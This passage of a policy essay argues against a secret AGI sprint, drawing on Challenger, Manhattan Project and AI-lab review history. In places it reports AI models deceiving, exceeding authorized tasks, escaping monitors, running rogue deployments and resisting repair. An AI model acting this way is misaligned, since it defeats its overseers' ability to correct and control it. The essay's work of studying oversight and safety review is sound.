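Compton later gave a different impression of how certain they had been. In a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, he recalled that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account and insisted that ignition had been impossible. LA-602 contains no probability, so the source of Compton's number is unclear.

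Whether or not Compton remembered his limit correctly, it shows how classification can exclude the people at risk from a decision. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Ending the war might have justified that risk, but almost none of those people knew that anyone was considering it. Better physics could not have determined how much risk to accept, because that depends on whose harm counts, and secrecy leaves that judgment to the people who want the project to succeed.

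### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a safety argument contains a serious flaw, and each reviewer has a 20% chance of finding it. If the reviewers are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is 0.8ⁿ. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that they share a blind spot and cannot see the flaw at all. Then the chance that everyone misses it is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw if they are independent | Chance that all miss it if they may share a blind spot |
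|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 39% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 10% |

If reviewers may share a blind spot, the first 20 provide nearly all the benefit, and another 30 reduce the chance of missing the flaw by only about one percentage point. It would be much better to divide the 50 into two groups of 25 with different training and sources, so that a blind spot in one did not affect the other. The chance that both groups miss the flaw would then be about 1%.

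Outsiders can be worth having even if they are less expert. The 20 insiders together miss the flaw 11% of the time. Adding five outsiders who are each half as likely as an insider to find it, but do not share the insiders' blind spot, reduces the chance that everyone misses it to about 6.5%. Adding 30 more insiders instead would reduce it only to about 10%. But if redactions leave each outsider with only a 2% chance of finding the flaw, adding the five outsiders also reduces it only to about 10%.

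Nobody knows how large these blind spots are. They probably grow when reviewers have learned the same theories, read the same briefing or used the same AI model to help them check. The experts at Vienna came from many countries, but that gave them little independence on the rods. The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms, which increase with the number of reviewers.

### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

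Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects arguments like the one about the atmosphere to recur inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. His *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) predicts that companies will by default keep the first AGI secret for months while using it to build more capable systems. He guesses that the public typically hears of a major new capability three to nine months after it first exists. An AGI project's leaders would want to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and attempts to shut them down.

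In Kokotajlo's scenario, only a few dozen people would work on making the system trustworthy and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved, because a president who already knows about a project will see a whistleblower as a traitor. But the president would lack the expertise to judge the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough, and would hesitate to bring in many experts because any of them might leak.

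The argument also depends on what kind of mistake the group might make. Some faults leave a system passive while people repair it, but others lead it to stop people from noticing or repairing them. If the system is more capable than its operators, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks a hurried project would probably produce a few of these, so he considers the most likely result to be a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend) that the people in charge believe is safe. The rough odds he gives in a footnote are not much help, because they add up to 95% and include categories missing from his list.

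He used to favor secrecy because he thought announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will probably find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo's middle course would keep the weights secret and open up most of the rest. Once a company's models passed a chosen benchmark score, it would publish how well its best internal systems performed. At least 10,000 outside researchers could test every model in internal use, under heavy monitoring. The company would also publish and update a safety case, which employees could criticize in public without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the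 problem.

The estimate probably exaggerates the benefit of numbers alone. If each of 10,000 researchers raised one mistaken objection a year, the project would receive about 27 a day. The proposal's main strength is that these researchers would come from different places and could test the model themselves instead of relying on the project's description of it. That would have helped in Vienna. The main weakness of the proposal is that some researchers might misuse their access or study the model in order to copy it. Monitoring would reduce that danger but not remove it.

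Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, only with better criticism. He also worries that whoever controls AGI could seize political power. A reader replying to the essay doubts that publicity would reduce this risk, because whoever chose the system's goals would still hold the power. Even if that is true, a researcher who finds a flaw can help prevent an accident without sharing in that power.

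### What outsiders can see at the AI companies

The leading AI companies now allow more outside review than Kokotajlo's scenario assumed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also shared information about how they used these models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Although METR's access was confidential, it could still publish a conclusion that was unwelcome to the companies.

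Outside reviewers' terms of access have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes.

METR's next project at Anthropic was much larger. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The reviewers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have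 surprised them. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI does speed up its own development this much, people have less time to notice a problem in one model before they use it to build the next.

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss more serious, because other readers would be most likely to notice something METR had missed when the evidence was ambiguous.

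METR did keep the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, which the experts in Vienna did not. A sprint could easily copy this rule for any findings it published.

The access also let outside reviewers raise a useful disagreement before any disaster had occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

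Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should see evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra points out that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. Published evidence would let companies learn from one another in enough detail to copy what works. It would also bring in scientists who could suffer from a disaster but have much less to gain from speed than employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. In its report on the attack, METR explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

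Outsiders may soon see less of the most capable models. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some want to keep future models internal, while others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

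Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it, and that may be the right decision for a model that is good at hacking. But it does much less to prevent loss of control. Mills notes that an unreleased model was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A company that never releases a model also never hears from the customers and independent researchers who would have found faults in it. Even without a government secrecy order, the people deciding whether to trust the model would increasingly be the people who built it, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

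### How far cleared reviewers can replace open criticism

The case for some secrecy is strong. A full description of how a model escaped its monitors could help another developer's model do the same, and details of a training method could help a rival catch up. Kokotajlo argues that a safety case would tell the Chinese government little it did not already know and would do little to speed up its work. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that this is too optimistic, because the best evidence about how much AI speeds up research may also show competitors how to speed up theirs. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to redact heavily, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions were necessary.

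Reviewers with clearances could avoid most of this conflict. They could read the logs, question the engineers and test the model without restrictions, which few public critics will be able to do. Secret review corrected the danger at Oak Ridge and correctly answered whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Drell panel had access to classified data when it found that officials had underestimated the risk of nuclear weapon accidents. A good cleared team might well be better at finding technical faults than many outsiders with little access.

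But such a team would be hard to keep independent. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate advanced AI by building it, so the skill accumulates inside the companies. Many qualified reviewers would therefore be former or future colleagues of the people they reviewed. Barkett and colleagues also describe how Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. When the agency's own engineers raised concerns about the process, managers there overruled them. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. In a secret program, the officials who wanted to finish early might also decide who received a clearance. They could choose agreeable reviewers, and no one outside the program would be able to tell.

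A program could limit these problems by giving two separate review teams full access and letting someone outside the program, such as a congressional committee, choose their members. The teams would probably find most of the faults that open criticism would, but they would do less to get them fixed. The designers of the RBMK knew about the flaw in its control rods for more than two years before the Chernobyl accident, and the nuclear weapons laboratories knew for much longer how to make old warheads safer. Public critics can embarrass leaders into acting, but cleared reviewers who are ignored can only repeat their warnings in secret, unless they have the power to stop the work.

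The program's reviewers also cannot speak for the people who would suffer from an accident. To take part in deciding how much risk is acceptable, those people have to know that the program exists and roughly how dangerous its reviewers think it is. This doesn't require publishing a model's weights. Rickover's reactors met the first condition. Their designs were secret, but Congress and the public knew about the ships, and legislators could question him about their safety. A sprint that kept even its existence secret, as the Manhattan Project did, would give outsiders no reason to ask about its safety.

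## How safety staff lose their influence

When outsiders have no reason to ask about a program's safety, the questions have to come from people inside it. Premise 4 of the argument against a sprint is that insiders who object lose influence. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger suggests that this doesn't require a ruthless boss. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan concluded that competent people who mostly followed the rules had gradually come to accept a danger that would have alarmed them at the start.

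Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. *Risk in the rules*, in Times Higher Education, quotes her saying that behavior outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

### The O-ring record

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the disaster to a joint between two segments of the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup for the first, sealed each joint against hot gas, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to the commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

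A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, so the backup ring might not seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, warned in a January 1978 memo that a poor seal could be catastrophic. In a second memo a year later, they called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Investigators found no reply to either memo, and the shuttle later began to fly.

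| Date | What engineers learned | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the pressure rose | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two more rings had eroded | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing |
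| January 1985 | Soot had blown past the first ring in two main joints on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, a ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed | The booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| January 1986 | A Thiokol task force was still looking for a solution | Staff marked the problem as closed five days before the launch |

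As people found more damage, they raised the amount they considered acceptable. In 1984 the margin between the worst erosion they expected and the worst they had tested was only about 5%. Erosion in one joint on the April 1985 flight then far exceeded the predicted maximum. NASA attributed this to a faulty leak check of that joint and kept using the same kind of analysis for the others. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, it was suspect for the rest.

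The leak check was probably making the damage to the seals worse. Technicians tested each seal by forcing air between the rings, and raised the pressure over the years to make the test more reliable. But the air blew holes in the putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As the pressure in the nozzle joints rose in two steps, the share of flights with damage there went from 12% to 56% to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes and accepted them to get a good test. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that his staff had the data showing the trend but had never assembled it.

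Each safe return seemed to confirm that the damage was tolerable. Richard Feynman, who also served on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. At 95% confidence, 24 safe flights rule out only a loss rate above about 12% per flight. None of those flights had launched below 53°F, so they gave no evidence about the risk of colder launches.

Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the cold flight mentioned temperature. Nine days later, the version that reached NASA's top-level review was a single chart that left temperature out. This didn't require anyone to hide anything, because senior reviewers have little time and every project has to summarize.

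### The night before the launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted temperatures in the 20s for the next morning. Thiokol's engineers had tested how quickly the rings sprang back after being squeezed. At 75°F, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second.

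According to the commission, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F in a teleconference that began at 8:45 that evening. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the shuttle might have to wait until April under such a rule.

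Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. When the call resumed at about 11:00, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

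Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Reversing the burden of proof mattered because the evidence was thin. Suppose the engineers thought there was a 30% chance that the seal would fail. That is far more than enough to stop a launch if launching requires 99% confidence that it is safe, but not if a delay requires 99% confidence that the seal will fail. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not, partly because he still lacked the better data on the rings that he had been trying to get since October.

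Better use of the existing data would have helped him. The managers looked at the temperatures of the seven flights with damage to the main joints, which ranged from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damage. All four flights at 63°F or colder did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage is

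C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

This somewhat overstates the case, since anyone who analyzes the data now already knows where to look. Still, a safety office exists to do this kind of analysis, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call where Thiokol objected to the launch. The launch director and the two most senior managers of the shuttle program never heard about the objection, and the shuttle lifted off with the joint at about 31°F.

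### Did the managers know what they were risking?

The commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. It concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission believed that the managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) also treats the change in management practice as a serious ethical matter because lives were at stake. The strongest version of this account is that the managers knowingly compromised safety to stay on schedule.

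Vaughan began with the same suspicion. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". She came to think that the managers had believed their repairs worked because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that researchers have assumed amoral calculation more often than they have found it. She cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public organizations, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

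Some arithmetic partly supports her. The accident grounded the shuttle for 975 days. A manager who cared only about the schedule, and could foresee this, would launch to save one day only if the chance of disaster was below 1 in 975, or about 0.1%. If he believed Thiokol's engineers, he would have waited. But Mulloy was worried about a delay until April, which was 63 days away. To avoid that, the same manager would accept a risk of up to 63/975, or about 6.5%. So a manager who knew that the danger was substantial could still have been tempted to launch to protect the schedule.

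Vaughan's account seems to fit the years before the launch better, when people at both organizations documented the damage and discussed it openly. The harsher account fits the last evening better, since Thiokol's managers had just heard their own engineers object and could see that the customer was unhappy. Some behavior fits both accounts. The Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told the commission that he had proposed closing a problem his team was still trying to fix "because I was asked to do it."

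The dispute matters for a sprint because penalties deter people who know they are taking a dangerous risk but do little to deter people who sincerely believe they are safe. Leaders who are sincerely mistaken need someone with enough standing to prove them wrong.

### Six levers of influence

Safety staff get that standing from ordinary administrative arrangements. A program can weaken all of them without firing anyone.

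| Lever | At NASA before the accident | In a secret sprint |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Marshall's safety director answered to the head of engineering, whose hardware he had to check | Safety staff might answer to the leader whose deadline they could delay |
| Power to halt | The booster manager could waive his own constraint on launches | Leaders could overrule a pause, and nobody outside would know |
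| Budget | At headquarters, one person spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10% | Safety tests would compete with training runs for the same chips |
| Information | A rule change in 1983 ended most reports of booster problems to the shuttle program's managers in Houston | Compartments could separate test results from the people able to interpret them |
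| Clearance | Played no known part | Leaders could exclude a critic by refusing access |
| Who leaves | A crew safety panel lapsed around the time its chairman retired | Worried staff might resign, and leaders would choose their successors |

Most of NASA's changes looked reasonable at the time. After the first four flights, NASA declared the shuttle operational, and several safety offices shrank because routine flights seemed to need less checking. The commission thought more flights required more checking, since there would be more problems to track. The 1983 rule change came from the director of safety in Houston himself, who wanted to cut unproductive paperwork.

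A safety office that reports directly to an agency's head does little good if its staff do not recognize a danger, or cannot stop a launch when they do. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report examined how NASA could have missed this warning.

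To keep their influence, safety staff probably most need the power to halt work and access to information. Under the Navy's SUBSAFE rule, a submarine can't be certified without signed evidence, which keeps the burden of proof on those who want to sail. A sprint could adopt the same rule for training runs, but it would be hard to keep after several runs had gone well and the paperwork had begun to look excessive.

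### What a resignation tells people

Safety researchers who lose their other means of influence can still resign, but each resignation leaves fewer people in the program who share their concern. Suppose that half of a project's 100 safety researchers are worried. Each year, 30% of the worried ones leave and 10% of the others do, and nobody replaces them. After three years, about 17 worried researchers and 36 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 50% to 32% although nobody has changed their mind. A leader who polled the staff every year would see confidence rising and might take it as evidence that the project was becoming safer. Replacing those who left with people eager to join would probably speed up the shift.

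A resignation that warns the public can make up for some of this loss, but classification weakens the warning. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled agreeing not to tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so the other scientists could not see his departure as an objection to the project.

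A researcher's departure is much stronger evidence of danger when it is known to be a protest. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year for personal reasons, plus a 10% chance of leaving in protest if the project is dangerous, or 1% if it is safe. Someone who initially saw a 10% chance of danger should raise it to about 53% on hearing of a protest resignation, but only to about 17% on hearing that a researcher left for an unknown reason, because researchers also leave safe projects, mostly for personal reasons.

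A public warning from a secret program has similar problems. The person giving it cannot show the evidence without breaking the law, and colleagues who confirmed it would take the same risk. Officials can say, perhaps correctly, that the critic saw only one compartment of the program. Secrecy could also slow departures, since people who cannot describe their work may find it harder to get another job. That would keep more worried people in the program, but it would improve safety only if they still felt free to object.

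### Four mechanisms in AI labs

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX cases, and find signs of all of them at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models:

- Production pressure comes from competition among the companies and between the United States and China. People who want caution have to win the argument against people who want speed.
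- False assurance comes from good test scores and from earlier models that caused no catastrophe.
- Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives.
- Independent oversight is weak because the companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies.

A company can complete every safety procedure and still drift into unsafe practices. NASA held its reviews before the Challenger launch on schedule and in the proper order, with all the required signatures. The leaders of a sprint could point to equally complete records.

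Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their argument. They have no "smoking gun", because researchers can recognize normalization with confidence only after a failure. The departures of safety researchers and the changes in companies' safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning. AI companies are also much more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing was. The paper treats companies and states as versions of the same thing, although their incentives differ, and this gap is important when applying its argument to a national sprint.

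All four mechanisms were present at NASA, which had a crowded schedule, a run of successful flights, reports that lost their warnings as they moved up to management, and safety offices that worked for the people they checked. The paper claims that these mechanisms appeared singly in the historical cases but appear together in AI, and takes this as a sign that AI is worse off. AI companies may instead resemble NASA more closely than the paper suggests, without being in a worse position.

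One proposed test distinguishes companies that are learning from companies whose standards are eroding. If a company is learning, revisions to its safety policies should follow new evidence about safety. If its standards are eroding, the revisions should follow rivals' releases and become more permissive. Anyone could run this test on companies' published policies. A secret program would publish none, so outsiders could not tell whether it was learning or letting its standards erode.

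### The AI companies in autumn 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, but that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

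Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs to protect its secrets, and safety researchers can break rules. But the effect on their colleagues does not depend entirely on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. If researchers are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious choice is to say less, so the evaluator learns less. In a classified program, the same dispute could lead to a criminal charge, and the researchers might not be able to publish a letter in reply.

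Two other people left by choice. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) includes OpenAI's response that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

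These cases fit the idea that worried people leave, but they don't show how common this is, because the public doesn't hear about researchers who raised a concern, got a good answer and stayed. Some people also stay while still worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and still works there. Coxon and Robinson were also free to explain why they left, so the public learned more than it would have from an unexplained departure.

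The best evidence against premise 4 came in the same season, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. Thiokol's engineers had a similar case and were overruled, but here a safety team's results stopped a planned commercial release, and the company said so publicly.

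That is a real but limited success. OpenAI gave up a release date, and it had another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready by November. The leaders of a sprint would have no release to cancel, so they would face the harder choice of whether to stop using or training the model itself.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The clearest official statement that speed should come first concerns the military's adoption of AI, a more modest goal than AGI. In a memo issued on January 9 by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and may have meant agreement among offices rather than the behavior of models. On either reading, he had decided in advance that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

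In a memo, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting rules and limits on sharing data. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses a request for data from the department's AI chief must justify the refusal within seven days. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they are deploying AI, but the memo does not require a similar count of failures. In a speech that month, Hegseth promised a wartime approach to "people and policies that block this progress" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

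There is a reasonable case for much of this. Military approvals can be slow enough that software is out of date when it arrives, and soldiers may die if an enemy has better tools. The memo also covers adopting AI, mostly commercial models that the public already uses, and contains no plan to build AGI. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. If one of them writes a bad report, somebody can correct it. But the same rules apply to AI agents for battle management, including strikes on targets, where some mistakes are permanent. A sprint that copied these rules would apply them to a system that nobody had released or tested in public.

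The department had already reduced its independent testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The director reports to the secretary and to Congress, a reporting line that NASA's safety staff lacked. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of new systems.

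Some of that work may have been redundant, and the armed services still run their own tests. But the Drell panel found in 1990 that the services had too much control over reviews of their own nuclear weapons, and this office exists to check their judgment. The office kept its legal independence and its access to the secretary, but its staff is about half its former size.

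## Why programs underestimate their own danger

When a program cuts back its independent testers, its leaders depend more on what they and their staff already believe. Premise 5 of the argument against a sprint is that both groups overrate their knowledge and control. Biased judgment can make a program start from too low an estimate of the danger, but the estimate can also be too low when nobody is biased, or because a calculation leaves out something nobody thought of.

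### Three biases, and how well they apply to organizations

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones. An engineer shows it if she simply expects a training run to go well. The planning fallacy is the narrower tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. She commits it if she allows six weeks for the run when the last three took ten. Motivated reasoning means arguing toward the answer one wants, usually by examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. She does this if a safety test fails and she looks for a fault in the test, though she never looked for one in the tests that passed.

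The best-known evidence for optimism bias comes from the psychologist Neil Weinstein. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), he asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On the whole, they rated themselves more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. A 2020 replication of one of his later studies, summarized in FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, found a weaker version of the same pattern.

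Some of this may be an artifact of the method, as Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) argue in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. Suppose that 6% of people will get lung cancer and that everyone already knows their own fate. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 6% answer +3 and the others answer −1. The mean answer is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which looks like optimism, although everyone is right. After controlling for such effects in five studies, Harris and colleagues found no optimism left. In two of the studies, people even overestimated severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, defend the bias with evidence of another kind, about how people revise their beliefs. They report that people come closer to the correct statistical rule after good news than after bad. The dispute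 is still open, so general optimism is a weak foundation for premise 5.

The planning fallacy has firmer support. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. They focused on their plan and explained away their past delays. This evidence is about lateness, which is not dangerous in itself. But a program that allows one month for a safety test that needs three will reach its deadline with the test unfinished, and somebody will then propose going ahead without it.

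These experiments studied individuals, many of them students. An organization might estimate better because its members' errors partly cancel out, or worse because its estimates pass through people who want the project to go ahead. The most direct evidence comes from construction, where Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion for *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). They found that the cost estimates used in deciding to build were systematically too low, and concluded that honest error could not explain this and that lying explained it best. The incentive, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), is that some project managers consider optimistic estimates necessary to get a project started.

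An agency or contractor that wanted money for a sprint would have the same incentive. Unlike a planner who lies about the price of a bridge, however, people who build a dangerous AI share the danger, so they have less reason to lie about it, though plenty of reason to want to believe it is small. But a false estimate of a rare catastrophe can go uncorrected for years, whereas a false cost estimate comes to light when the bills arrive.

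### Why the most optimistic party goes first

Suppose several governments could each start a sprint, and all of them judge the risk without bias. Some will still overestimate it and others will underestimate it, and those that underestimate it are the most likely to start. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

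Take a true risk of 10% and five parties whose errors are independent and typically one unit in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A party that is one unit too low would put the risk at about 4%, and one that is one unit too high at about 23%. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five falls on average 1.16 units below the true value:

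−2.20 − 1.16 = −3.36, which corresponds to a risk of about 3.4%.

In the example at the start of the argument, going ahead made sense only if the risk was below 5%. If the risk is actually 10%, each party has a 23% chance of estimating it at below 5%. With more parties, it soon becomes likely that at least one will make this mistake.

| Number of parties | Typical lowest estimate | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
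|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 6% | 40% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 72% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 92% |

Real governments and AI companies read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent. If half of the variance in the errors were shared by all five parties, the lowest estimate would typically be about 4.7% instead of 3.4%. The selection effect would be weaker, but all five could be wrong in the same direction.

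A party that knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding a larger margin before it acts. In one model by Bostrom and colleagues, each of four parties should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of its own error. A government could apply this by asking why other capable states have not started a sprint. Secrecy makes the question harder to answer, since other states may have started without telling anyone.

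The model also assumes that everyone wants the common good and that it doesn't matter who carries out the project. Neither is true of a national sprint, and this probably makes the selection worse. The first state to start may have the lowest estimate of the risk, but it may also care least about harm to foreigners or value winning most.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from people who acted when most of their contemporaries would have refused, and Daniel Ellsberg could hardly have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. The objection is fair for whistleblowers and inventors, although people may remember the successes better than the failures. It is weaker for a project whose failure would be irreversible.

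### The shuttle estimates, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

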